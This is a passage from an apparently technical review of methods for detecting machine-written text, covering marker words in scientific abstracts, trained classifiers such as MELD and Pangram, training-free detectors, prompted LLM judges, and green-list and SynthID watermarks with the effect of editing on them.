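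Rarer words give much stronger evidence. In 2024 "delves" was 28 times as common as projected. If the projection is right, only one in 28 of the abstracts with the word would have contained it without models, so at least 96% of them were machine-assisted. An editor who flagged only "delves" would make few false accusations but would miss nearly all the machine-assisted text, because few abstracts contain the word.

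Searching for many rare words at once helps less than one might expect. For December 2025, the 200 rarest marker words gave a lower bound of 11% on the share of abstracts written with a model's help. If the true share is 68%, models added one of these words to only about one in six (11/68) of the assisted abstracts that would otherwise have had none. Even if the true share were 25%, they did so in fewer than half.

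Common marker words catch more machine-written texts than rare ones, but none appears in all of them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) measured marker words in abstracts that models had written under sixteen conditions. The most frequent marker appeared in at most 88% of the abstracts.

Adding common words to the list causes many false alarms. In 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, 83% of full papers already contained at least one of the 251 words that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries. An editor who treated any word from that list as proof of machine writing would have wrongly flagged all of those papers.

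### Counting several words

One compromise is to flag a text only when it contains several markers. If words appeared independently, seven words as informative as "these" would raise the probability from 68% to 99%. But in human writing they don't. In 2022, 93% of American papers and 64% of Turkish papers contained a word from the list of 251, and Holzwarth and colleagues take such differences as a rough sign of how well authors know English. An author with a wide English vocabulary is likely to use several of these words, so multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence against that author.

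The alternative is to set the required number of marker words by testing it on old text. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, did this with 149,452 abstracts that the American Society of Civil Engineers published between 2000 and 2025. They first used frequency gaps to estimate that 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025 were LLM-assisted. To compare the style of assisted abstracts with that of the rest, they also had to identify individual assisted abstracts.

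One study compiled 69 rare marker words and nine common ones, such as "enhance", "offer" and "insight". It tested different minimum counts for each group and, among those that flagged on average less than 1% of abstracts from before 2023, chose the one that flagged the most abstracts from 2024 and 2025. This rule flags an abstract that contains at least two of the common words and at least two of the rare ones. It flagged 11.9% of abstracts in 2024 and 18.8% in 2025, for a total of 1,701, or about 15% of the abstracts published in those two years.

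The false positive rate rose from 0.2% for abstracts from 2000 to 0.9% for those from 2019 and 1.6% for those from 2021. Many of the marker words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT. Abstracts also grew from about 150 words in 2000 to 200 in 2025, and a longer abstract has more chances to contain four particular words. The rate for human-written abstracts in 2025 is therefore probably closer to 1.6% than to the average of 0.7%, and it could be higher.

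Even so, a flag on a 2025 abstract is fairly strong evidence. The rule flagged 18.8% of that year's abstracts. If it flags 1.6% of human-written abstracts, false alarms account for at most 1.6 of those 18.8 percentage points, so at least 91% of the flags are correct. A flag on a 2023 abstract is weak evidence. The rule flagged 2.7% of abstracts that year and 1.5% the year before, so more than half of the 2023 flags could be false.

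The rule also misses many assisted abstracts. If 26.9% of the 2025 abstracts were assisted, it caught about two thirds of them. But the frequency gap gives only a lower bound, and if the true share was 50%, the rule caught only a little over a third. Changes in the unflagged abstracts also suggest that it missed some. Their vocabulary became more varied in 2024 and 2025, after becoming less varied for two decades, and they contained fewer hedging words such as "might" and "possibly". The same changes were much larger in the flagged abstracts. Sanger and Maurer suggest that some unflagged abstracts were machine-assisted but that people may also be picking up the style.

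The flagged abstracts did not stand out in their use of em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of ChatGPT. Publishers may have changed the dashes during typesetting.

Sanger and Maurer make no claim about who wrote any particular abstract, and they chose not to identify the ones they flagged. Their rule was good enough to compare the style of two groups, since averages can still be usefully compared when some abstracts are misclassified.

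### GPTZero's public word list

Since October 2024 GPTZero, the company behind the detector of the same name, has published lists of the words and phrases most typical of machine text, which teachers can use as marker words. For each term, it estimates from 3.3 million texts how many times as common the term is in machine text as in human text. Schmalz and Tack (2025), in *Can GPTZero's AI Vocabulary Distinguish Between LLM-Generated and Student-Written Essays?*, tested the lists published up to March 2025, which contain 245 different terms, but not GPTZero's detector, which also uses other signals. They used essays rather than scientific papers, with 1,000 by university students, 1,000 by an older version of ChatGPT and 1,000 by an older version of Anthropic's Claude.

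They put the terms into a naive Bayes classifier, which repeats the "these" calculation for every term and multiplies the results. With $h_t$ and $m_t$ as in the mixture estimator, but for whole texts instead of sentences, and $b$ for the assumed base rate, the odds that a model wrote text $x$ are

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\ \prod_{t\in x}\frac{m_t}{h_t}\ \prod_{t\notin x}\frac{1-m_t}{1-h_t}$$

The classifier is "naive" because it treats the terms as independent. Schmalz and Tack set $b$ to one half and estimated the shares from all the essays except the one being tested. They also tried a version that counts how often each term occurs, and ran both versions on every word in the essays instead of GPTZero's terms.

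The table gives results for the counting version. The false positive rates follow from the published precision, the share of flags that were correct.

| Essays to detect | Terms used | Detection rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | GPTZero's January–March 2025 list | 8% | 0.3% |
| ChatGPT | All GPTZero terms | 53% | 7% |
| ChatGPT | Every word in the essays | 88% | 5% |
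| Claude | All GPTZero terms | 7% | 4% |
| Claude | Every word in the essays | 95% | 2% |

GPTZero's terms worked best in the version that records only whether each term is present. It was right on 75.5% of the ChatGPT and student essays, catching 59% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagging 8% of the students'. On Claude's essays it was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

Only 98 of the 245 listed terms appeared anywhere in the 3,000 essays. GPTZero rated "provides valuable insights" as 464 times as common in machine text, but it occurred only about 20 times in the 1,000 ChatGPT essays. "Fostering", which GPTZero rated as only 9 times as common, occurred more than 220 times. Ranking by ratio puts rare phrases at the top, and these have the same weakness as "delves". Some terms, such as "study aims to explore", are also more typical of abstracts than of essays. GPTZero's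 terms might therefore do better on scientific text, but Schmalz and Tack did not test this.

### Weights for the whole vocabulary

The classifiers that used every word did better because small differences in hundreds of ordinary words add up. Estevanell-Valladares, Picazo-Izquierdo and Mitkov (2025), in *Detection of AI-generated Content in Scientific Abstracts*, found the same on scientific text. They collected abstracts from before 2021 in twelve fields, from physics to sociology, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a second abstract for each paper from its first ten pages. They trained the classifiers on 80% of the papers and tested them on the rest, keeping both abstracts of each paper in the same set.

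One of their classifiers gives each word a weight and decides by the total weight of the words present. It ignores word order, yet it was right on 97.2% of the test abstracts. DistilBERT, a small neural network that takes word order into account, reached 97.4% after training on the same abstracts as the first classifier.

Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues also asked eight LLMs to label each abstract "human" or "machine", without giving them any examples. Most were right about half the time. GPT-4.1 was right 48.7% of the time, although it had written all the machine abstracts. Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored best on the study's main measure but labelled almost every machine abstract "human". The result shows that a model can write in a recognisable style without being able to recognise it. The test used 2025 models with a bare prompt, so newer models or better instructions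 might do well.

The 97% accuracy was measured on a test set in which half the abstracts were machine-written, all by one model with one prompt. If only 10% of abstracts were machine-written, and the simple classifier had the same error rate on both kinds of text, about one in five of its flags would be wrong.

Some of the accuracy may also come from differences unrelated to style. Nakajima and Mizuno noticed that their PNAS abstracts had passed through indexing services that turned subscripts into forms such as "CO(2)", while the models' rewrites kept their original typography. Before training their own detectors, they converted all texts to the same plain form, which changed 46% of the rewrites and 17% of the human abstracts. Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues describe no such step, so their classifiers may have learned some typographical differences along with the vocabulary.

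An accurate classifier can still be a poor way to estimate how much of a collection is machine-written. When Liang and colleagues compared methods on peer reviews, counting detector flags gave much larger errors than the mixture estimator, even though one of the detectors was a neural classifier trained on the same reviews. The estimator also takes far less computation, about 68 arithmetic operations per sentence against 2.7 billion for a neural detector.

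A good estimate for a collection is also little help in judging a single sentence. Suppose again that a word appears in 2% of human sentences and 6% of model sentences, and that a model wrote 25% of the collection. Finding the word in a sentence raises the probability that a model wrote it from 25% to 50%. Most sentences lack the word, and for them the probability falls only to 24%.

Evidence from marker words accumulates over a whole abstract, and Nakajima and Mizuno used their frequencies to build a detector for single abstracts. It needs labelled human and machine texts to set its weights, so it is a trained classifier, though a very simple one. Like their neural detectors, it missed most rewrites by some new generations of models when trained only on rewrites by older ones.

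## How trained classifiers work and how accurate they are

A classifier that adds up word weights gives "crucial" the same weight wherever it appears. A neural classifier takes each word's context into account, so it can also learn differences in phrasing and sentence structure. Companies that sell neural detectors publish only part of how they work. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe their detector in detail in *MELD* and have released the trained model and code, so anyone can examine how it was trained and how it classifies a text.

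### Matched pairs

Li and colleagues started from the source files of 3.09 million arXiv papers, kept only papers with no version from 2021 or later, and cut the prose into passages of about 600 words. They gave each passage to one of four downloadable models, made by Google, Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI. Seven of the nine instructions asked the model to rewrite the passage, for example by polishing, paraphrasing, shortening or expanding it. The other two asked for a new section based on the paper's abstract. A program replaced equations and citations with numbered placeholders before each rewrite and restored them afterwards.

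After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues had 1.25 million pairs of human passages and rewrites. Both members of a pair have the same subject, equations and references, so the classifier has to learn differences in wording rather than topic. To test whether pairing helps, the researchers also trained two versions on about 12% less data each, one missing whole pairs and the other missing one member of every pair. At a false positive rate of 1%, the full detector caught 98.3% of machine texts, the version with fewer pairs 96.7%, and the version with no pairs 94.6%.

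About 42% of the arXiv examples labelled "machine" are human-written passages that a model polished, and they may keep up to 90% of the original's five-word sequences. MELD therefore learns to flag human text that a model has lightly edited, even though some policies permit such editing. The researchers discarded rewrites that were nearly identical to the source, including 22.6% of those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, because they would have taught the classifier to label human prose as machine text.

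The human passages kept the line breaks of the authors' source files, while the models usually wrote continuous paragraphs, so counting line breaks was enough to tell the two versions apart in 93% of pairs. To remove this clue, the researchers added and removed line breaks at random in both kinds of text, which reduced the figure to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues combined the arXiv text with public collections of human and machine writing, including news, essays and peer reviews. The full training set has 10.3 million texts. The machine texts come from 78 models or model versions, which they sorted into seven families: GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and a mixed group for the rest.

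### From tokens to a document score

The core of MELD is an encoder, a neural network that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into 1,792 numbers based on the token and the text around it. MELD condenses these to 48 numbers, which give the token's position in what Li and colleagues call a style space. Training moves the positions so that human and machine writing end up in different regions.

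The space also contains fifteen reference points, whose positions MELD learns during training. Eight are human anchors, and the other seven are centres, one for each model family. Human writing gets several anchors because a mathematical proof, a peer review and a news story have little style in common. A token looks human if it lies near any human anchor.

Let $u$ be the token's position, $a_k$ the human anchors and $p_g$ the centre of family $g$. The token's score for that family is

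$$s_g=\tau\Big(\min_k\lVert u-a_k\rVert^2-\lVert u-p_g\rVert^2\Big)+b_g$$

where $\tau$ and $b_g$ are numbers that MELD also learns. For illustration, take $\tau=1$ and $b_g=0$. A token whose squared distance is 9 from the nearest human anchor and 4 from the Claude centre scores 5 for Claude. A token that lies closer to a human anchor than to the centre gets a negative score. MELD caps scores at plus or minus 30, which limits the influence of any single token, and then merges the seven family scores into one that is close to the largest.

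The document's score is the average of its highest-scoring quarter of tokens. Suppose a model wrote 150 of a passage's 600 tokens, and these score 8 while the human-written ones score −8. The plain average is −4, which suggests human writing, but the top quarter averages 8. When Li and colleagues replaced this rule with a plain average, AUROC fell by 1.3 points on documents that were 10% machine-written.

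They also replaced the eight anchors in the finished detector with a single one. Every human text in their calibration set then scored above zero, compared with 0.8% before. This shows that the trained MELD detector relies on having several anchors. They did not retrain it, so a detector trained with one anchor from the start might still work.

Before scoring a text, MELD removes markup and invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones. Other detectors can be sensitive to formatting. Reformatting arXiv passages, for example as lists or tables, changed the scores of ModernBERT-Detect, an openly available classifier, more than having a model rewrite them did. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human passages, the classifier flagged 7.7% in the worst format and 0.8% with standardised formatting.

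### Weighting the families and setting the threshold

The training set has 2.6 million GPT texts but only 66,000 from Claude, less than 1% of the machine total. A classifier that simply minimised its average error could ignore Claude at almost no cost. MELD instead calculates a separate error for each family, giving equal weight to that family's texts and to human texts, and then averages the seven:

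$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{g=1}^{7}\frac{1}{2}\big(E_g+E_{H,g}\big)$$

Here $E_g$ is the average error on machine texts from family $g$, and $E_{H,g}$ is the average error on human texts when MELD tests them for that family. On held-out validation text, the lowest AUROC for any family was 99.7%, against 99.8% overall. Li and colleagues did not report results without the equal weighting, so it is unclear how much the weighting contributes to this evenness.

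Setting a detector's threshold requires only human text. MELD's developers scored 22,190 human texts of nine kinds, including papers, peer reviews and news, and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded. The detector may miss more text from a new language model, but its false positive rate on a given set of human texts stays the same.

MELD's false positive rate depends on the kind of human text. With this threshold, it flagged 1.6% of all human texts in the validation set, 0.7% of human arXiv passages and 5.5% of human validation texts of at most 192 words. A short text has fewer tokens in its top quarter, so a few odd phrases can raise the average. Many abstracts are about that short. If 10% of submissions are machine-written and MELD detects 97.5% of them, as it did on validation text at a false positive rate of 1%, then 94% of its flags are correct at the arXiv rate and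 66% at the short-text rate.

Li and colleagues recommend recalculating the threshold on human-written text similar to the text being tested. They did this in their study of 5.9 million scientific texts, using separate thresholds for different fields and sections. They also warn that MELD's "P(AI)" value is a rescaled score, not a probability.

### Accuracy on 2026 text and on RAID

MELD's developers tested it on 31,448 texts written by four current chat models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The texts were of eight kinds, including abstracts, news and recipes. MELD caught 99.7% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, and at least 99.3% of those from each model. Its training data included older or related models from all four families, but not these four models. MELD also caught about 98% of arXiv passages rewritten by two DeepSeek models, whose family was absent from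 the training data.

The 99.7% measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of text, but an editor should expect somewhat less. The researchers used the test's own human texts to set a threshold that fixes the false positive rate at 1%, but an editor has to choose a threshold in advance. The task was also simple, because the models wrote the abstracts outright from a topic line. On a collection in which experts had edited machine text, MELD's AUROC was only 82%. On M4GT, a public benchmark, it was 77.5%, and none of the nine other detectors in the comparison did better.

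*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides an independent benchmark for detectors, because developers usually test them on their own data, which makes their accuracy claims hard to compare. It covers eight kinds of text, including paper abstracts. Eleven models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, wrote the machine versions under different settings, working from the paper's title for abstracts. The researchers then disguised the machine versions in eleven ways, such as swapping synonyms, adding misspellings or replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. The benchmark contains more than six million texts.

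Dugan and colleagues ran twelve existing detectors on RAID, setting each threshold, where possible, to flag 5% of human texts. On machine texts that had not been altered to evade detection, the commercial detector Originality did best, catching 85%, while GPTZero caught 66.5%. Detection varied widely by model. GPTZero caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's texts and 97.1% of GPT-4's, but only 24.8% of those from the base version of MPT, an open model without chat training. Few scientists would draft a paper with that model, so the averages probably understate how well the detectors worked on text that journals received in 2024. A more widely relevant finding was that discouraging a model from repeating words, through a setting, lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points even when the text was not altered afterward.

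RAID also has a public leaderboard. Developers run their own detectors on a reserved part of the benchmark and submit the scores, which a program compares with hidden labels. With all the disguises included, at a false positive rate of 1%, MELD caught 99.2%, Grammarly's detector 98.2%, QuillBot's 98.1% and GPTZero's 92.9%. But MELD's training set includes other RAID texts, so it had already learned from the same models and prompts. It also removes look-alike letters and invisible characters, which completely undoes two of the disguises. Its score is strong evidence that it can handle known models and disguises, but much weaker evidence that it can handle 2026 models, since RAID was published in 2024 and contains only text from older ones.

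GPTZero detected 66.5% of undisguised machine-written texts on RAID in 2024 and 98.4% on the RAID leaderboard in September 2026, both at a false positive rate of 5%. Part of the gain may come from a better detector and part from developers having had two years to study RAID's public texts.

### Pangram's retraining on its own mistakes

Pangram's developers have published its training method but not the detector itself. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) start from 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including three million scientific papers. For each document they use, they have a model write a matching "mirror" text. To mirror an essay, for example, they ask a model for a suitable title and then for an essay of the same length with that title. For other texts, they give the model the opening sentences and ask it to continue.

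Adding more pairs at random soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 40,000 texts per kind of writing, and even a million texts in total did not raise accuracy above 98%. Most examples were so easy that the network learned nothing more from them. Emi and Spero therefore searched for hard ones, in a cycle with four steps:

1. Train a classifier on about 360,000 texts, human and mirror.
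2. Run it over the large pool of human documents and collect those it wrongly flags, up to 10,000 for each kind of writing.
3. Generate a mirror for each wrongly flagged document, and add both to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat the search until the classifier stops improving.

The machine-written mirrors in step 3 keep the classifier from relying on subject to tell human text from machine text. Without them, it could learn that every text on the human documents' subjects is human.

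Emi and Spero measured the effect on about four million human-written documents kept out of training. The false positive rate fell from 1.54% to 0.04% on scientific papers and from 2.29% to 0.02% overall. These documents came from the same sources as the training pool, which makes the test easier than one on unfamiliar writing. Email is a better test because they excluded it from training, and there the rate fell from 6.6% to below 1%.

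The search finds only human documents that the classifier flags, not machine text that it misses. This may help explain why Pangram flagged almost no human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test but missed most of the abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer.

Pangram's figures for newer versions are better still. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human-written document in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34%. It also gives an AUROC of 99.16%, which is inconsistent with the other two numbers. A detector that catches 99.66% of machine text at that false positive rate must catch at least as much at every higher one, so its AUROC must be above 99.6%. The reported AUROC must come from a harder set of texts or from a different score.

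Pangram also says that version 4 detects 98.83% of machine text disguised with 13 common "humanizer" tools, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. Epoch AI, a research group, tested an earlier form of evasion by having models imitate an author's style from samples. The June 2026 versions of Pangram and GPTZero missed 10.1% and 10.8% of these texts.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes reference lists and AI translations from the detector's intended use and warns that extracting text from PDFs can cause errors. An editor who uploads a whole PDF of a manuscript may therefore be testing material that Pangram isn't meant to judge.

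### Training-free detectors

Training-free detectors rely on the fact that a language model gives a probability to every possible next word. After "the difference was statistically", for example, "significant" is very likely. Running a finished text through a model shows how likely each of its words was. The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

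A perplexity of 9 means the model scoring the text was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Models tend to pick words that other models also find likely, so machine text should have low perplexity. In RAID, the average perplexity measured with Llama 7B was 9.1 for human texts, 5.0 for GPT-4 texts and 3.4 for ChatGPT texts.

GLTR, from 2019, checks how high each word in a text ranks among a language model's predictions. DetectGPT uses another model to make small changes to the text and measures how much less probable the text becomes. The probability usually drops more for machine-written text, because the generating model had already chosen likely wording. Fast-DetectGPT is a quicker version of the same method. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity under one model with the perplexity of a second model's predictions under the first, which corrects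 for subjects that make any text hard to predict.

All of these methods can wrongly flag human text that a model has memorised. Emi and Spero give the example of the US Declaration of Independence, which perplexity detectors flag as machine-written because it appears so often in models' training data.

Li and colleagues ran three training-free detectors on the same 2026 text as MELD. The table compares the results with those on HC3, an older collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions. It also includes three trained classifiers.

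| Detector | Type | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on 2026 text | Detection rate on 2026 text at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLTR | Training-free | 99.5% | 42.4% | 0.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Training-free | 99.1% | 70.5% | 17.0% |
| Binoculars | Training-free | 79.4% | 45.2% | 0.6% |
| RoBERTa-ChatGPT | Trained | 100.0% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ModernBERT-Detect | Trained | 98.6% | 99.7% | 95.5% |
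| MELD | Trained | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

On the 2026 text, GLTR and Binoculars did worse than guessing, giving the human text a higher machine score than the machine text more often than not. Training alone doesn't prevent this, since RoBERTa-ChatGPT, which was trained on early ChatGPT text, did worst of all.

These comparisons come from MELD's developers, and a detector's results can depend heavily on its settings. Dugan and colleagues found that Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 5%, a detection rate too high to be consistent with its AUROC of 79.4% on HC3. The texts differ, and the set-up may have differed too, but poor settings are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.6% and 99.7%.

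Training-free detectors can beat a badly calibrated classifier on older machine text. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, trained a classifier on RAID and tested it on CHEAT, a collection of human and ChatGPT-written academic abstracts. The classifier caught 99.2% of the machine abstracts but also flagged 45.7% of the human ones. Of the training-free detectors, Binoculars caught 99.5% and flagged 4.7%, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged 0.3% of the human abstracts but caught 9% of the machine ones. The classifier's high false-alarm rate was partly due to a poorly chosen threshold, and a stricter one would have reduced it.

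*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) tested classifiers on two collections of question-and-answer text, one with answers by ChatGPT and the other with answers by the open model Mistral 7B. The study matched human and machine answers in length so that a classifier couldn't succeed by learning that models write longer ones. Five trained neural classifiers each reached an AUROC of at least 99.4% on the collection they were trained on, but all did worse on the other. Perplexity alone reached about 91% without any training.

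### Asking a language model

Asking a chatbot whether a text is machine-written also requires no labelled examples. In the 2025 test by Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues, this worked little better than guessing, but it now works about as well as the best trained classifiers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked them to list their observations before deciding. The texts came from 24 public datasets that included academic writing and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a trained classifier, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts.

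The lack of false alarms among 9,687 texts supports Pangram's claim to a very low false positive rate but cannot confirm the company's figure of 0.0041%, because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.04%. The study is not fully independent, since one of its authors works at Pangram and the company donated credits for using its detector. The datasets were public, so both detectors may have seen some of the texts in training. On 200 stories that appeared after that training, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction.

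At list prices, checking 1,000 documents of about 750 words costs $27 with a prompted model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and $376 with Pangram 4.1. Prompted models also give reasons that an editor can check, but the reasons can mislead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave as a reason that a person must have written a text because it contained a date from before language models existed. This reasoning can fail when a model has edited an old paper, because the old dates remain. Among texts that a model had written or edited from a person's ideas, Opus 5.5 judged 80.3% of the prose correctly overall, but only 35.4% when it used this reasoning.

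## Watermarks placed in the text by the model

The company that runs a model can add a watermark to the text as the model writes, so detection doesn't have to rely on style, as it does with a trained classifier. At most points in a sentence, several next words would do equally well, and software normally picks one at random. A watermark uses a secret key to influence the choice, and anyone who holds the key can later check whether the words in a text fit it. The text contains no hidden characters, and a reader sees nothing unusual.

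### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme simple enough to check by hand. For each new token, the generating system does the following:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
2. A program combines the secret key with the previous token, or the previous few, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
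3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, for example a quarter of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
4. The program adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token, and the system draws the next token from the adjusted scores.

In most of their tests, Kirchenbauer and colleagues added 2 to the logit of each green token, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. This pushes the text strongly towards green tokens where many words would fit, but changes little where only one does. For example, a red word with a probability of 99.9% still has about 99.3% if all the alternatives are green.

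The tester doesn't need the model. With the key, a short program rebuilds the list for each position and counts how many tokens are green. A person who knows nothing of the lists should hit green about as often as chance predicts. If the text has $T$ tokens, the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and the tester counts $G$ green tokens, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

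With 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, the expected number of hits by chance is 50, and the standard deviation, the denominator of $z$, is 6.1. If the tester counts 80 hits, $z$ is 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when $z$ exceeds 4, which here means at least 75 hits. They put the false positive rate at 3 in 100,000, using the normal approximation. An exact calculation for this example gives about 6 in 100,000.

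If a person rewrites the second half of the passage, the 100 surviving tokens still contain about 40 hits, and the 100 new ones contain about 25 by chance. The total of 65 gives a $z$ of about 2.4. About one in a hundred human-written passages would score that high, so the evidence is too weak to support an accusation.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on passages of about 200 tokens in which OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, continued news-like web text. With a quarter of the vocabulary green and 2 added to the green scores, they detected 99.4% of about 500 passages and flagged no human ones. Adding 1 instead reduced detection to 73%. The missed passages were mostly ones in which the model had little choice of words, such as a news story it reproduced almost word for word and a sports report it filled with dates and time zones.

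### SynthID-Text

The green list slightly distorts the model's probabilities by making green words more likely. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this. In its basic step, a small tournament, the system draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses the key and the previous tokens, usually four, to give each candidate a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The full system runs several such rounds. Averaged over all possible scores, each token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it, but the winning tokens score 1 more often than they would by chance. To test a text, the key holder recomputes the scores and averages them.

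Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the strength of the signal from one round. Let $C$ be the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens, which is the chance that both draws pick the same one. The winner then scores 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1-C}{4}$$

If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, $C$ is 0.5 and the probability that the winner scores 1 is 62.5% instead of 50%. If one word has a probability of 95%, the winner's probability of scoring 1 is at most 52.5%. If only one word is possible, both candidates are the same, so the tournament adds no watermark signal.

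Google tested the system by serving watermarked answers to some Gemini users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over about 20 million responses showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers. The test did not measure how often the mark survives in text that people go on to use. Nature Asia's summary of the paper also describes a second mode, which makes the mark stronger but lowers text quality somewhat.

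### What a detected watermark proves

The tester can calculate a watermark's false positive rate in advance. Developers of a trained classifier have to measure its rate on human documents, and the result holds only for similar writing. The green list comes from a random key unrelated to the author. Someone who writes "crucial" in every paragraph is no more likely to use green words than someone who never does, so the test avoids most of the false alarms that style-based detectors raise against particular groups of writers.

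A conference that tested 75,000 human-written reviews would expect about two false flags for each provider's watermark at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, compared with 75 at a rate of 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that each token is drawn independently, but repeated phrases violate this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a biography scores a hit every time the name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. This does not help when the same phrase recurs across papers. With one fixed key and a one-token context, "significant" is green after "statistically" in every paper or in none. Longer contexts and several keys reduce the effect, but Delbianco and colleagues warn that length, language and topic can shift scores. A provider should check its calculated rate on human text of the kind being tested.

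A positive result shows only that the text carries one provider's mark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the test cannot separate text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. When Claude translates a paper, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. Proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the test to detect, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofread text can still test positive. A journal that permits language editing therefore could not treat a mark as proof of misconduct.

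A negative result proves even less, because the author may have used another company's model, which has a different key, or a model with no watermark. Both schemes work in the software that draws each token, not in the model itself, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can run it with ordinary software and get unmarked text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not mark its text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

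### How editing weakens the mark

Scattered edits do more damage than the example of the rewritten half suggests. To recompute a token's score, the tester needs the token itself and the $h$ tokens that came before it. Changing one word therefore spoils the evidence from the next $h$ words too. Delbianco and colleagues show that if an editor replaces a random share $e$ of the tokens, the share of positions that still carry a signal is

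$$\rho=(1-e)^{h+1}$$

If the green-list example uses a one-token context, replacing half the tokens at random leaves only a quarter of the positions intact, because both the token and the one before it must survive. The expected count falls to 57.5 hits, compared with 65 if half the positions were intact, and $z$ falls to 1.2.

The tester can't tell which positions survived editing, so the intact ones are mixed with noise. If a fraction $\rho$ of positions survives, the text has to be $1/\rho^2$ times as long to give the same strength of evidence as before editing.

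| Tokens replaced at random | Positions intact, one-token context | Positions intact, four-token context | Length needed, four-token context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 2.9 times |
| 25% | 56% | 24% | 18 times |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | about 1,000 times |

A simpler rule ignores the noise and requires a text only $1/\rho$ times as long. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, that rule overstated how much editing a watermark can withstand by a factor of nearly two.

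A short context would resist editing better but is less secure. With a one-token context, an outsider can collect a lot of marked text, tabulate which words follow which, and reconstruct the lists. Real editors tend to rewrite some sentences entirely and leave others alone, which damages the watermark less than the same number of scattered changes. The table better represents a word-by-word polish.

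Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the company's detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. If 10% of the passages an editor tests came from OpenAI's models, about 90% of flags on unedited text would be correct. After that much editing, only about 65% would be correct, and the detector would miss five in six of the watermarked passages.

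The 80% is well below the 99.4% in the 2023 test, even though that test used a much stricter threshold. The 2023 test used OPT-1.3B, a weak model that often gives many possible next words a similar probability, and it strongly favored words on the green list. Current models probably have fewer likely next words to choose from, and providers do not want to distort those choices.

Other recent results differ mainly in how much editing they allow. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, for a watermark that likewise leaves the model's word probabilities undistorted. *TTMark* (2026) describes an add-on that marks pairs of tokens jointly. In its test, GPT-5 mini rephrased 30% of each passage or translated the passage into another language and back. The add-on raised SynthID-Text's detection rate at 0.1%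 false positives by 13.3 percentage points after rephrasing and by 12.3 after translation. SynthID-Text alone must therefore have missed many of the edited passages.

*SAMark* (2026) compares a new watermark with ten existing ones and finds that most of the existing ones leave no detectable signal after extreme paraphrasing. The new watermark is tied to the meaning of the text instead of to particular tokens, and survives such paraphrasing better.

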